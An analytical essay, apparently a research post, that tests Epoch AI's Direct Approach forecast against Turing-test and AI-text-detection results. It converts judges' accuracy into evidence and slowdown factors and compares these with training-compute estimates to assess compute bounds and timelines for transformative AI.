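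One of the frequent AI users whom Russell and colleagues hired to read articles leaned much more strongly toward "human". This reader answered "AI" only when the signs were very strong, so accuracy understates the reader's skill. On the plain articles by o1-pro, the reader caught 5 of the 30 AI texts and flagged none of the 30 human ones. That 58% accuracy would correspond to 0.09 nats for an unbiased judge. The evidence the reader used comes to about 0.7 nats, or eight times as much, when calculated from both the detection and false-alarm rates (with a standard correction for the zero).

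### A chatbot without a persona and a group of practiced readers

In the three-party test, GPT-4o without a persona won 21% of its games, so judges were right 79% of the time. That corresponds to 0.65 nats per witness. OpenAI has not published GPT-4o's training compute, so the calculation uses GPT-4's 0.14 nats per token. If judges read the maximum of about 270 tokens, the slowdown factor s is about 58.

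But GPT-4o's messages may have been much shorter. *Inverse Turing Bench* (Hager, Rathi and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the persona prompt from this experiment, and the prompt's notes on the chat interface include an instruction to keep most messages under 30 characters. The prompt without a persona probably contained the same notes. Four messages of that length are about 27 tokens, which would make s about 6. The whole range from 6 to 58 comes from the lack of a token count.

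Even the 0.65 nats is doubtful, because the same judges identified ELIZA only 77% of the time. ELIZA's replies contain plenty of evidence, since two recent language models, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5, identified it from the transcripts every time. The human judges' errors with ELIZA must therefore come from inattention or odd ideas about AI, and such errors cap the accuracy the test can show. GPT-4o's 79% is right at that cap. An attentive judge might have been nearly perfect with both machines, so the s for GPT-4o is better read as an upper limit for such a judge.

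Russell and colleagues' five frequent users caught 92.7% of GPT-4o's articles and wrongly flagged 3.3% of the human ones. One of the paper's tables gives 4.0% for the second rate, which changes the result little. These rates give a d′ of 3.3, which means the judges used about 5.4 nats of evidence per article. The articles were up to 1,300 tokens long, so an ideal judge could get at most 180 nats from each, and s is about 35 or less. If the average article was 650 tokens long, s is about 17.

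So by this measure, people who work with AI text every day do no better than casual players of an online game, whose s was about 15. It is hard to believe that they are no more skilled, and a likelier explanation is that s grows with the length of the text. The first few signs of AI writing are informative, but further repeats of a word like "crucial" add little once the reader has decided. The formula assumes that the judge keeps collecting the same fraction of the evidence throughout the text.

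### Why a 73% win rate fits no slowdown factor

GPT-4.5 with a persona won 185 of its 254 games in the five-minute test, or 73%, so its judges were right 27% of the time. The three-party formula has no solution for 27%, because even an infinite slowdown factor only lowers accuracy to Φ(0), which is 50%. That is the accuracy of a judge who guesses with no evidence, and any evidence the judge uses raises it.

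GPT-4.5's conversations differed detectably from the human ones, so it would be a mistake to record this result as an infinite s or as an extreme case of indistinguishability. If the two sets of conversations had followed the same distribution, every judging method, even a prejudiced or foolish one, would have been right half the time in the long run. Chance alone would almost never produce 185 wins in 254 games, so the judges' verdicts depended on a difference between the texts. Someone who reversed every verdict would have been right 73% of the time, which requires the text to contain at least 0.37 nats of evidence per witness. The judges used this evidence but took it as pointing to the wrong witness.

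Jones and Bergen discuss whether a win rate this high means that the model failed a test of indistinguishability, and reply that people also vary in how human they seem, so one real person could regularly beat another. This is true, but the Direct Approach compares the model with the whole distribution of human text. A model that always plays the same introverted 19-year-old differs from a varied group of students and online workers, even if it plays the part perfectly.

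Hager and colleagues tested directly whether the evidence was in the transcripts by having software choose the human in each of 557 pairs from the five-minute experiment. GPTZero was right 89% of the time. It did worst on ELIZA, which doesn't write like a language model. Without the ELIZA pairs, its accuracy works out at 93%, and the persona made no clear difference. On the same conversations, human judges were right 69% of the time without the persona and 40% with it. The persona also lowered Claude Opus 4.6's accuracy from 96% to 59%.

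A classifier that used only word frequencies did no better than chance on these transcripts, while a small language model that Hager and colleagues trained on labeled examples reached 78% accuracy. The witnesses therefore differ in subtler ways than how often they use particular words.

These results also let us estimate s without a scaling law or a token count, because GPTZero and the human judges judged the same text. GPTZero's 93% accuracy corresponds to 2.2 nats of evidence per witness, and the human judges' 69% to about 0.23, roughly a tenth as much. An ideal judge would do at least as well as GPTZero, so s for these judges was at least about 10 when the models had no persona. This assumes that GPTZero did about as well on those conversations as on the rest, which Hager and colleagues' description suggests.

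*Beyond pass or fail* (Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues, 2026) separates the evidence in a text from a judge's use of it more systematically. Each of its 3,824 participants saw two answers, one by a person and one by GPT-4 or GPT-5, to a question about what a character in a short story was thinking. Every answer was correct, so participants could not identify the model by its mistakes. A simple classifier that used 12 features, such as length, typos and punctuation, identified the source 98% of the time for GPT-4 and 93% for GPT-5. People's accuracy, estimated from the published d′ values, was about 75% for GPT-4 and about 60% for GPT-5.

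Measured in nats, the classifier's evidence fell to about half from GPT-4 to GPT-5, while the evidence people used fell to about a seventh. Relative to the classifier, people had a slowdown of about 10 with GPT-4 and 30 with GPT-5. These figures are imprecise, because accuracy close to 100% gives only a rough estimate of the classifier's evidence. But Zhao and colleagues also found a plausible cause for the increase. GPT-4's answers were longer than people's and GPT-5's were not, yet many readers still took length as a sign of AI. They made little use of typos and punctuation, which had become better clues. Frequent chatbot users relied on these newer clues when the task was to find the AI answer. So the slowdown s can change from one model to the next even for similar readers.

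Zhao and colleagues also used GPT-4 as the judge, and its results show a reversed clue. GPT-4 saw the same answers in two tasks and tended to choose the longer one in both. It scored above chance when asked to pick the AI answer, but was right less than 30% of the time when asked to pick the human answer. This is also the best counterexample to Rahimov and colleagues' rule that accuracy below 50% means a faulty experiment. Judges would be 50% accurate against a perfect copy of a human, but their accuracy can fall below that if they have wrong ideas about what machines are like.

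Their other criticisms of the three-party test are stronger. Judges got no bonus for being right, took no quiz on the instructions, and switched between judging and being judged. Rahimov and colleagues fixed all three problems in their own version and report that a language model failed it, although the same model passed a simpler two-minute test. Better incentives might well have raised the accuracy of Jones and Bergen's judges. But carelessness pulls accuracy toward 50%, so it can't explain why those judges were right only 27% of the time.

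The misreading also occurred when judges did not take part in the conversation. In *Judging the Judges*, Rathi, Bergen and Jones gave 50 students transcripts of finished two-party tests. The students took real people for human 73% of the time. They took GPT-4o for human 30% of the time with a minimal prompt, 64% with a sarcastic character, and 84% with a casual persona that made spelling mistakes. The first prompt corresponds to 0.65 nats of evidence used and the second to 0.03. If the replies were equally long, the slowdown factors for these two prompts differ by a factor of about 20, even though the model was the same. No slowdown factor fits the third prompt, because the students took GPT-4o for human more often than they did real people.

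The same experiment supports treating a chat as a text that someone reads. Judges who asked the questions were right 64% of the time, while those who only read the transcripts were right 60% of the time, a difference that was not statistically significant. The readers benefited from other people's questions, so this doesn't show that questions are useless.

### Errors that distort the conversion

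Segersven and Henttonen preregistered the prediction that Finnish judges would beat chance against GPT-5.2. The judges did not do so significantly, so the model met the criterion for passing, but 36 games are too few to show that the judges could not detect it. In a simple one-sided test, they would have needed about 24 correct verdicts to beat chance, and judges with a true accuracy of 60% would fall short in roughly three out of four experiments. The Finnish data are compatible both with no ability to detect the machine and with an accuracy of two thirds, which gives s of about 150 at 200 tokens and 0.14 nats per token.

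Jones and Bergen acknowledge that passing by this standard means confirming a null result. ELIZA's low win rate shows that the judges weren't purely guessing, but the test could still miss a small difference between people and a machine much better than ELIZA. A range for the judges' accuracy is useful to report because it converts into a range for s.

Comparing judges' accuracy without accounting for how much text they read can be misleading. Judges at Canterbury identified GPT-4-Turbo 97% of the time, and judges in the five-minute test identified GPT-4o 79% of the time. The Canterbury judges read about 300 tokens and used about 3.7 nats, or 0.012 nats per token. If GPT-4o's messages came to 50 tokens, which is well within the possible range, its judges used 0.013 nats per token. The whole gap in accuracy could therefore come from the amount of text rather than from more perceptive judges.

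Dividing by length isn't enough, because people don't always use the extra text. Hager and colleagues found that accuracy did not rise steadily with conversation length, and human judges stayed near chance at most lengths. In *The Collective Turing Test* (2025), people correctly told real group discussions from simulated ones 61% of the time. Longer threads helped at first, but accuracy was back near chance at 16 posts, possibly because readers lost focus. If s were constant, accuracy would have kept rising with length, so a value measured on a short chat may be too low for a long document.

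On average, Russell and colleagues' nine readers flagged 77% of GPT-4o's articles and 25% of the human ones as AI-written, which gives an s of about 180 for articles of the maximum length. This pooled figure doesn't describe any of the readers, because the five frequent users had an s of about 35, while the other four had one at least 50 times higher. Those four used between 0 and 0.1 nats of evidence, so their s may have no upper limit.

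Pooling can also mix judges who interpret the clues correctly with judges who draw the opposite conclusion from them. In the five-minute test, students were right about Llama 55% of the time, and Prolific workers were right 35% of the time. The students' result fits a large slowdown factor, though it could also be chance. No slowdown factor fits the workers' result. Pooling the two groups gives Llama a win rate of 56%, which means the judges were right 44% of the time. That is close enough to 50% that a reader might take it for near-perfect imitation.

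## Comparing the prediction with the compute that trained the models

Different tests gave slowdown factors from about 6 to more than 100, and no slowdown factor fits GPT-4.5's results with a persona. Most of those calculations used GPT-4's divergence per token for other models too. But Barnett and Besiroglu's central claim is about how detection changes as training compute grows, so checking it requires a compute figure for each model.

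### How much compute the models took

OpenAI disclosed that GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens, took 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP to train. It has released no such figure for the later models in the Turing tests, so the best estimates come from Epoch AI, which keeps a list of models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. Its estimate for Llama-3.1-405B, 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, is the most reliable because it is calculated from the model's size and the amount of training text. Epoch AI estimated GPT-4's training compute from the hardware and training time at 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, close to the figure Liu uses.

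Epoch AI estimated GPT-4o's training compute from its benchmark scores. For each benchmark, it fitted a curve relating compute to score using models of known compute, then found the compute that matched GPT-4o's score. The median estimate across benchmarks was 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. When Epoch AI tested the method on models whose compute it already knew, the error averaged a factor of 2.2. In a separate breakdown of OpenAI's spending, Epoch AI gave GPT-4o a range of 1 × 10^25 to 5 × 10^25 FLOP.

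Estimating compute from test scores is partly circular here, because the question is whether compute predicts how a model does in another test, the Turing test. This matters most for GPT-4.5, where the estimate from test scores is 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP and the estimate from hardware is higher. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI used 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 90 to 165 days. If each chip did about 3.5 × 10^14 useful operations per second, which is typical of large training runs, the total is between 1 and 5 × 10^26 FLOP. The hardware range is the better one to use, since it doesn't depend on the model's performance.

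GPT-5 probably took less compute to train than GPT-4.5. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes this to new post-training methods that teach a model to reason. These methods could let a developer match a model's performance with roughly a tenth of the pre-training, and OpenAI applied them to a smaller model. Epoch AI gives no FLOP figure for GPT-5.

Better algorithms complicate the comparison, because the Chinchilla law describes the training methods of 2022. Converting physical FLOP into effective FLOP requires an estimate of how much efficiency has improved since then. In the blog post *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting*, tmychow assumes a fourfold gain each year, or sixteenfold over the two years between GPT-4 and GPT-4.5. A factor of 16 lengthens the prediction by only about half, because the formula is not very sensitive to compute. The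 correction should count only the gains that lower a model's loss on human text. GPT-5's reasoning training, for example, raised its scores on coding and search, but that doesn't show that it predicts human writing any better.

The table gives each model's predicted k-performance, using physical FLOP and the original scaling law.

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Main evidence | Tokens, s = 10 | Tokens, s = 53 |
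|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 3.1 × 10^23 | OpenAI's disclosure | 70 | 360 |
| GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10^25 | Hardware and training time | 130 | 690 |
| GPT-4o | 1–5 × 10^25 | Benchmark scores | 120–150 | 620–790 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | Model size and amount of text | 140 | 760 |
| GPT-4.5 | 1–5 × 10^26 | Hardware and training time | 170–210 | 880–1,130 |
| GPT-5 | Less than GPT-4.5 | Epoch AI's reasoning about costs | Less than GPT-4.5 | Less than GPT-4.5 |

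GPT-4.5 used 5 to 24 times as much training compute as GPT-4, while its predicted length is only 30% to 60% greater. Because the prediction changes so slowly with compute, uncertainty about compute has little effect on it, but a real test of the law has to include much smaller models.

### What a pass requires

The same formula, solved for compute, gives the training a model needs to last a given number of tokens.

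| Length | s = 10 | s = 53 | s = 10, refitted law | s = 53, refitted law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 tokens | 4 × 10^22 | 8 × 10^17 | 7 × 10^21 | 6 × 10^17 |
| 100 tokens | 4 × 10^24 | 7 × 10^19 | 3 × 10^23 | 3 × 10^19 |
| 150 tokens | 5 × 10^25 | 1 × 10^21 | 3 × 10^24 | 3 × 10^20 |

In the five-minute three-party test, judges probably read 25 to 55 tokens from a model with a persona. Llama had about a thousand times the compute that the Direct Approach requires for 50 tokens at s = 10, and GPT-4.5 had at least 2,500 times. Both margins are far larger at s = 53. Even in the 15-minute games, where judges may have read 150 tokens, Llama's compute was only slightly below the strictest figure. The passes therefore agree with the Direct Approach.

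This agreement is weak evidence, because the formula predicts that almost any language model would pass. At s = 53, a model needs about 10^18 FLOP of training compute to go undetected for 50 tokens, which a single H100 can do in under an hour. The smallest GPT-3 model, with 125 million parameters, was trained with more than 200 times as much.

This prediction about readers has some support, since those in Jakesch and colleagues' study could not recognize Airbnb profiles of 40 to 80 tokens written by a GPT-2 with 774 million parameters. Chat results are harder to reconcile with a slowdown factor of s = 53. Judges in the 2023 public test took GPT-3.5 for a human in only 14% of 28 games, after reading roughly 35 tokens. GPT-3.5 almost certainly took at least as much compute as GPT-3, so s for those judges was about 8 or lower. The same calculation gives 80 to 160 for the preregistered test a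 year later, so a formula with one slowdown factor can't fit both results.

The 90% standard is also much easier for a model to meet than the pass mark of a Turing test. If a model has exactly the compute that the table requires for 50 tokens, the judge gets 1.76 nats of usable evidence from those tokens. In a three-party test of that length, the judge would identify the machine 91% of the time, so the model would clearly fail. To keep judges down to 55% accuracy over 50 tokens, a model would need about 10^31 FLOP at s = 53, which is tens of thousands of times GPT-4.5's compute, and about 10^36 FLOP at s = 10.

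A fairer comparison therefore uses the win rate the formula predicts. If a judge reads 50 tokens from each witness, the formula predicts the following win rates for the five-minute test.

| Model | Predicted win rate, s = 10 | Predicted win rate, s = 53 | Actual, no persona | Actual, persona |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 22% | 37% | 21% | Not tested |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 22% | 37% | 38% | 56% |
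| GPT-4.5 | 25% | 38% | 36% | 73% |

Without a persona, the win rates fall almost exactly within the predicted range. This is the method's best result, but there are two reasons not to read much into it. First, the range is wide, and ELIZA, which needed no training, won 23% of its games. Second, the amount of text the judges read is a guess. If they read the maximum of 270 tokens, the predictions for Llama fall to 3% and 21%, and its actual 38% exceeds both.

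Llama and GPT-4o have the same central estimate of training compute, so compute explains none of the 17-point difference between their win rates. That difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Both models that were given a persona did far better with it than the formula allows.

The Canterbury experiment, in which judges read about 300 tokens from GPT-4-Turbo, supports the opposite conclusion. At s = 53, the predicted accuracy is 81%, and judges with that accuracy would get 36 or more of 37 verdicts right in fewer than 1 in 200 experiments. At s = 10, the predicted accuracy is 98%, close to the actual 97%. The model replied too quickly, which may have made it easier to identify than it would have been from the text alone.

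### Bigger models at a fixed length

OpenAI's researchers ran the best available test of compute in 2020, while developing GPT-3. They had eight models of different sizes write articles of about 200 words for 25 headlines and subtitles from the website newser.com. Around 80 Americans per model then read a mixture of real and generated articles and rated each on a five-point scale from "very likely written by a human" to "very likely written by a machine". Accuracy is the share of answers that were correct, excluding "I don't know".

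This experiment suits the Direct Approach unusually well. Article length stayed nearly constant while compute grew 1,400-fold, and the models were trained only to predict the next token. They generated text by continuing a prompt that contained three sample articles.

OpenAI trained all eight models on the same 300 billion tokens, so the divergence per token follows from the scaling law's two penalties rather than from the formula for an optimal split. It falls from 0.97 nats for the smallest model to 0.31 for the largest. The last column gives the accuracy the formula predicts if s is about 690, the value that best fits all eight results.

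| Parameters | Training compute (FLOP) | Readers' accuracy | Predicted accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 2.3 × 10^20 | 76% | 67% |
| 350 million | 6.4 × 10^20 | 61% | 65% |
| 760 million | 1.4 × 10^21 | 68% | 64% |
| 1.3 billion | 2.4 × 10^21 | 62% | 63% |
| 2.7 billion | 4.8 × 10^21 | 62% | 62% |
| 6.7 billion | 1.2 × 10^22 | 60% | 62% |
| 13 billion | 2.3 × 10^22 | 55% | 61% |
| 175 billion | 3.1 × 10^23 | 52% | 60% |

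The formula correctly predicts that detection becomes harder as compute grows, but it underestimates the effect. Readers' accuracy fell by 24 points from the smallest model to the largest, compared with a predicted fall of 7. The predictions for these two models are off by more than sampling error, since they fall outside the 95% intervals of 72% to 80% for the smallest and 49% to 54% for the largest.

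The gap is wider when measured in evidence. Readers used about 1 nat per article from the smallest model and about 0.005 from the largest, a 200-fold drop. Even at the most favorable ends of the two intervals, the drop is more than 30-fold. The scaling law predicts a threefold drop, or about 4.5-fold with the refitted constants. If D is right, the slowdown factor, which Barnett and Besiroglu predicted would be constant, must have grown from about 250 to at least 4,000 within one experiment, on the same kind of text and with similar readers.

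Post-training can't explain this failure, because these models had none. A likelier cause is that the loss measures differences that readers don't notice. OpenAI's researchers list factual errors, repetition, non sequiturs and odd phrasing as signs that a machine wrote a text. The average loss also includes thousands of slight preferences for one ordinary word over another, which no reader would notice. If larger models lose the obvious errors before the slight preferences, readers lose their evidence much faster than the loss falls.

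Misreading probably also made the decline steeper. Only 12% of readers gave the right answer for the largest model's most convincing article, which was about a split in the United Methodist Church. Only 61% did for the article that was easiest to detect, about Joaquin Phoenix's tuxedo. When most people get an article wrong, the conversion to nats understates how much of the text's evidence they responded to.

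Barnett and Besiroglu remark that an ideal judge needs very few tokens to recognize a model trained with very little compute, and that humans will fall far short of this ideal. Humans did fall short, but contrary to what they expected, the shortfall was smaller with the smallest model than with any other, except possibly the third, whose 68% was well out of line with its neighbors.

### Different prompts at fixed compute

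A prompt doesn't change a model's training, so the formula predicts the same win rate with or without a persona. But GPT-4.5's win rate rose from 36% without a persona to 73% with one. Under the formula, no amount of compute could produce that increase, because more compute only raises the win rate toward 50%.

Llama's results among students allow a calculation because both win rates are under 50%. The students were right in 74% of games without the persona and 55% with it, so the evidence they used fell about thirtyfold. Reducing D that much by increasing compute would take about 4 billion times as much. The persona also shortened the replies. If they contained a fifth as many tokens, the evidence per token fell about sixfold, which would still take about 100,000 times the compute. These estimates are rough, since the students' 55% could easily be 50% or 60%.

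The results for GPT-4 are similar. In their 2023 public test, Jones and Bergen found that judges took it for a human in 6% of games with the worst prompt and about 50% with the best. After adjusting for how often judges recognized real people, switching from the worst prompt to the best cut the evidence they used by a factor of about 22. The increase in training compute from GPT-3 to GPT-4 should have cut the evidence per token by less than half.

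Jones and Bergen defend their results by arguing that a prompt only reveals an ability the model already gained in training. They argue that every AI system needs some instructions, and that a model with none would fail simply because it would admit to being an AI. Developers could also produce the same behavior by fine-tuning, without a prompt. A trick of style can't fully explain the results of a three-party test, since the machine has to seem more human than half of the real people it meets. Dolan (2026), in *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans*, quotes Jones as saying that it is "relatively easy to prompt these models to be indistinguishable from humans".

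This is partly right, since no instruction would turn GPT-3 Small into a convincing chat partner. If training limits what a prompt can achieve, the Direct Approach should be compared with each model's performance under its best prompt. Among models given the same good prompt, those trained with more compute should then do better.

There is little evidence that models trained with more compute are better at passing as human. GPT-4.5, which had more compute than Llama, was judged human 73% of the time, against 56% for Llama with the same persona. GPT-4 far outdid GPT-3.5 in the public test, but in the preregistered test they scored 54% and 50%. GPT-5 and Llama scored within four points of each other in the 15-minute games. Two or three comparisons between models from different developers and years can't separate the effect of compute from the effects of other differences. The researchers also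 picked the persona and the two main models in the same trial, so a different prompt might have favored a different model.

Detection software offers a more direct check of whether the prompt removes evidence from the text or only stops people from using it. If the persona revealed a hidden ability to write exactly as people do, the software's accuracy should fall as much as the judges' did. Hager and colleagues found no clear effect of the persona on GPTZero, although it sharply reduced the accuracy of Claude Opus 4.6. At least part of the difference between model and human therefore remained in the text. The reply holds for the ability to seem human to an ordinary judge, but not for indistinguishability, which is what D measures.

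### More text from the same model

According to the formula, evidence grows in proportion to the number of tokens, so a judge who beats chance should do better with more text. The table gives four comparisons relevant to this. Each predicted accuracy at the longer length is calculated from the accuracy at the shorter one, which removes s and D from the calculation.

| Writer and judges | Shorter text | Accuracy | Longer text | Predicted accuracy | Actual accuracy |
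|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELIZA, Prolific workers | 8 messages | 73% | 22 messages | 84% | 83% |
| Deliberately bad model, news readers | 216 words | 86% | 464 words | 94% | 88% |
| GPT-3 (175 billion), news readers | 216 words | 52% | 498 words | 53% | 52% |
| Llama with persona, Prolific workers | 8 messages | 35% | 22 messages | No prediction | 44% |

ELIZA's result matches the prediction almost perfectly, but the sample is so small that accuracy may not have changed at all. ELIZA also isn't a language model, so the match supports the rule that evidence accumulates but doesn't test the predictions about compute.

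The news results come from a second experiment by OpenAI's researchers, which used 12 Reuters articles instead of the 25 from newser.com. To check that readers were paying attention, the researchers included a 160-million-parameter model that they had deliberately made worse by withholding the sample articles and making its output more random. Readers' accuracy on its articles rose by only 2 percentage points when the articles more than doubled in length. The 95% interval for the longer articles is 84% to 91%, so the predicted 94% is too high. Inattentive readers may explain the shortfall, since some people will misjudge even obvious cases at any length.

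For GPT-3, the prediction and the result both stay close to 50%, and the experiment was too small to distinguish 52% from 53%, so the result is not evidence against the role of length. OpenAI's researchers cite earlier work by Ippolito and colleagues in which people became more accurate as they saw more tokens.

If Prolific workers had kept misreading the same clue, their accuracy on Llama should have fallen from 35% to about 27% with nearly three times as much text. Instead, it rose to 44%. This is consistent with the idea that longer conversations bring out clues that judges read correctly, which partly offset the misleading ones. But a difference this large between two groups would arise by chance about one time in nine, and the change disappears when the students and Prolific workers are pooled.

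The variation in game length within the five-minute study is harder to use. Judges were more accurate in longer games against Llama but less accurate in longer games against ELIZA. Judges could stop early, and one who recognized ELIZA at once had no reason to continue, so the judge was more often unsure in the long games. Wald's ideal judge would show the same pattern. The 15-minute study avoided this problem by making every judge stay to the end, and it found no effect of the number of messages.

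GPT-5's win rate after 15 minutes was 59%, compared with 76% for GPT-4.5 after five minutes with judges from the same source. The drop is in the expected direction, but it can't be attributed to conversation length alone, because GPT-5 probably also had less training compute.

### Base models and assistants

The scaling law gives the loss of a base model, which has learned only to predict the next token of human text. Every language model in the five- and 15-minute three-party tests had been through post-training, which rewards answers that people prefer or that solve a task. Post-training doesn't require a model to use each word as often as people do, so an assistant in its default style can be further from human text than its base model. In that case, the scaling law's D is too low.

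Post-training determines whether a model answers a greeting with "hey" or with three polite sentences and an offer of help, but the amount of compute it uses doesn't indicate the size of this effect. According to Epoch AI, until about September 2024 most developers used roughly 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. Adding 1% to a model's compute lengthens the predicted survival by 0.15%. For OpenAI's reasoning models, Epoch AI assumed that post-training took 1% to 30% as much compute as the base model, and even 30% lengthens the predicted survival by only 4%.

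Different post-training could account for the 17-point gap between Llama and GPT-4o at similar compute, though differences in pre-training data might also contribute. The strongest evidence that habits from post-training matter comes from Chakrabarty and colleagues, who fine-tuned GPT-4o on single authors' books and saw Pangram's detection rate fall from 97% to 3%. Fine-tuning on books is next-token training on human text, so it makes an assistant somewhat more like a base model again. It also teaches the model one author's style, and the experiment can't separate the two effects.

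It is less clear whether people find base models harder to recognize than assistants. Readers were right 52% of the time about 500-word articles by GPT-3, a base model trained with less than a hundredth of GPT-4o's compute. In Russell and colleagues' study, people who rarely used AI were also right about 52% of the time on articles by GPT-4o, an assistant. Neither post-training nor a hundredfold increase in compute made a visible difference to accuracy between these two groups of untrained readers.

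Frequent users were right about GPT-4o's articles 95% of the time, largely because they recognized a chatbot's vocabulary and sentence structure. A base model should have fewer of those habits, so these readers would probably be less accurate on its text. They might still do well, because a base model makes more errors of other kinds, such as drifting off the subject. None of these studies tested practiced readers on text from both a base model and the assistant built on it.

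A base model is also at a disadvantage in a chat because it continues a document, so without careful formatting it may write the judge's next question as well as its own answer. Post-training makes a model keep to its turn and follow a persona prompt, both of which help in a Turing test, but it also gives the model the style that judges and software recognize. The net effect could raise or lower the win rate and may differ between models. Fine-tuning a base model on ordinary people's chats would be one way to teach it turn-taking without the assistant's style. Jones and Bergen similarly suggest that fine-tuning could replace the persona prompt.

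## What the comparison says about the compute bound for advanced AI

The Direct Approach's target task is writing a scientific manuscript of 5,600 tokens, probably at least 100 times as much text as judges read from a model with a persona in a five-minute chat. For a manuscript of that length, the original formula gives a bound of about 2 × 10^31 FLOP if the judge's slowdown factor s is 53, Epoch's median guess. If s is 10, a low value from the Turing tests, the bound is about 10^36 FLOP, nearly five orders of magnitude higher. Training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP.

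### Which judge sets the bound

A more skilled judge needs less text to distinguish a model's writing from a human's. To go undetected by such a judge for a whole manuscript, the model must write more like a human, which takes more training.

| Judge | s | Compute for 5,600 tokens (FLOP) | Relative to GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low estimate from chats | 10 | 1 × 10^36 | 50 billion times |
| Frequent AI users, if the articles averaged 650 tokens | 17 | 3 × 10^34 | 1 billion times |
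| Frequent AI users, if the articles had 1,300 tokens | 35 | 2 × 10^32 | 10 million times |
| Epoch's median guess | 53 | 2 × 10^31 | 1 million times |
| 85th percentile of Epoch's poll | 290 | 3 × 10^26 | 13 times |
| News readers in the GPT-3 experiment | 690 | 1 × 10^24 | One twentieth |

The figure for the news readers can't be a real bound, because GPT-4 had 20 times that compute and did not transform science. These readers might have taken GPT-4's papers for a scientist's, but only by overlooking the mistakes in them. A reader raised the same problem in the comments on *A proposed method for forecasting AI*, the blog post that introduced the method, noting that the forecast gave about a 12% chance that transformative AI already existed. Barnett replied that this was not so bad for a model that ignored the historical record. Epoch AI later adjusted the forecast for the fact that runs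 of about 10^25 FLOP had not produced such AI. The adjustment makes the absurd cases less likely, but it doesn't show which judges are too weak for the premise.

Very good judges, such as frequent AI users, also catch models by harmless habits of style, so a bound based on their judgments is safe but higher than it needs to be. The tightest valid bound would come from a judge who notices every error that matters to the work and nothing else.

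Barnett suggests choosing s by estimating the length of text over which Chinchilla can reason coherently about 90% of the time. Someone who would trust it with a tweet but not a short blog post would set s between 10 and 50. This kind of reasoning led Barnett to a central estimate of 10^30 to 10^35 FLOP and a "reasonable hard upper bound" of 10^40. Turing-test judges relied mostly on style, so an s estimated from their judgments measures a different skill and can't simply replace Epoch's guess.

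The required length is at least as uncertain as the judge's ability. A k-performance of 5,600 tokens means the judge needs, on average, one paper to become 90% sure. By the conversion for two-party tests, a judge who has to decide after exactly one paper would be right about 83% of the time. A model that only just meets the bound is therefore fairly easy to tell from a scientist. Lowering the judge's accuracy to 62% requires a k-performance ten times as long and about three million times the compute. Lowering it to 55% requires more than 10^42 FLOP at s = 53, which exceeds Barnett's hard upper bound.

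Varying the required k-performance across Epoch's 80% range, 2,000 to 222,000 tokens, alone moves the compute bound by 13 orders of magnitude. Barnett and Besiroglu thought this uncertainty might be larger than that from the scaling law. No Turing test can reduce it, because it is about how long a text advanced AI must be able to write indistinguishably from a human.

The refitted scaling law lowers the manuscript figures to about 2 × 10^29 FLOP at s = 53 and 2 × 10^33 FLOP at s = 10. However, it also lowers any s measured on a model of GPT-4's size by 40%, which raises the compute estimate and cancels a little more than one order of magnitude of the reduction.

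### Forecasts from the same formula

Epoch's 2023 forecast put the median date for transformative AI at 2029, with a 57% chance by 2030 and 85% by 2050. The middle of its range for k-performance is about 21,000 tokens, or nearly four manuscripts. At that length and s = 53, the formula gives a compute requirement of about 10^35 FLOP.

Epoch AI then lowered the requirements because they were an upper bound and it wanted a central estimate. It scaled the distribution by 5/7 around 10^25 FLOP, which presumably lowers the 10^35 requirement from ten orders of magnitude above that point to about seven, or 10^32. Epoch AI argued that the bound was unlikely to be more than a few orders of magnitude too high if autoregressive models, which write one token after another, remained dominant. The fraction 5/7 is a judgment and does not come from the scaling law or the detection data. Because the median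 of 2029 reflects the lowered requirements, it is not the date at which AI developers would reach the bound.

Liu used the same formula and reached a much more pessimistic result. Assuming s = 10 and a 4,000-word paper, Liu calculated that a model would need two billion times GPT-4's compute to write the paper. If GPT-4's compute cost $10 million, that would cost about 200 years of world output. My table's figure for s = 10 is about 25 times Liu's, mostly because Liu assumed a shorter paper and a stricter stopping rule, and the 6.5th power magnifies such differences.

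The cost also depends on hardware prices and algorithms staying as they were. If algorithms became four times as efficient each year, which is one estimate of their recent progress, they would make up the factor of two billion in about 15 years. Epoch's forecast includes such gains, which is a large part of why the two results differ.

Liu concludes that the first artificial general intelligence will not be a scaled-up GPT, a transformer that has only learned to predict lightly filtered text. This fits with the estimate being an upper bound, because if imitation takes that much compute, developers will probably first find a method that needs less. But that method may still start from a language model and add other kinds of training, as developers now do.

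Convergence Analysis tested the forecast's sensitivity to its inputs and found that reasonable-looking changes moved the median decades later. Epoch's forecast changed between versions, and these runs started from a default median of 2033. Narrowing the range for s from 6.6–433 to 5–100 moved the median to 2039. A range of 2–5, for judges almost as good as the ideal discriminator, moved it to 2076, and making the required text ten times longer moved it to 2057. The range of 5–100 is the closest to what the Turing tests and detection studies found, so narrowing s to fit that evidence delays the median by about six years in this model. The delay is small because effective compute grows very quickly in the forecast.

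That expectation matters as much as the judge. *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* kept the detection part of Epoch's model but replaced its assumptions about spending and algorithmic progress with forecasts from a tournament. The median year moved from 2036 to 2052 with the experts' forecasts and to 2065 with the superforecasters'.

Barnett and Besiroglu, who developed the method, never relied heavily on its date. Barnett wrote in the original post that the approach would most likely be useless for forecasting, though perhaps better than the alternatives. Their later timelines are also longer than the forecast's. *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast* gives Barnett's median as 2035 to 2040 for economic growth above 5% a year. The description of the 2025 podcast *AGI is Still 30 Years Away* gives Besiroglu's expectation as 2045 or later. Neither mentions the Direct Approach,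 and neither the two authors nor Epoch AI appears to have published a reassessment of it in light of the Turing-test results.

### Whether indistinguishability implies competence

GPT-4.5 passed the five-minute test with small talk, slang and feigned ignorance, so a model can seem human without being good at anything difficult. This doesn't refute the premise, which only concerns the task that the model imitates. The pass shows that GPT-4.5 can chat like a particular kind of young person, whereas Barnett and Besiroglu ask for work that a trained expert can't tell from another expert's. A pass in a casual chat is therefore almost no evidence about the bound for science.

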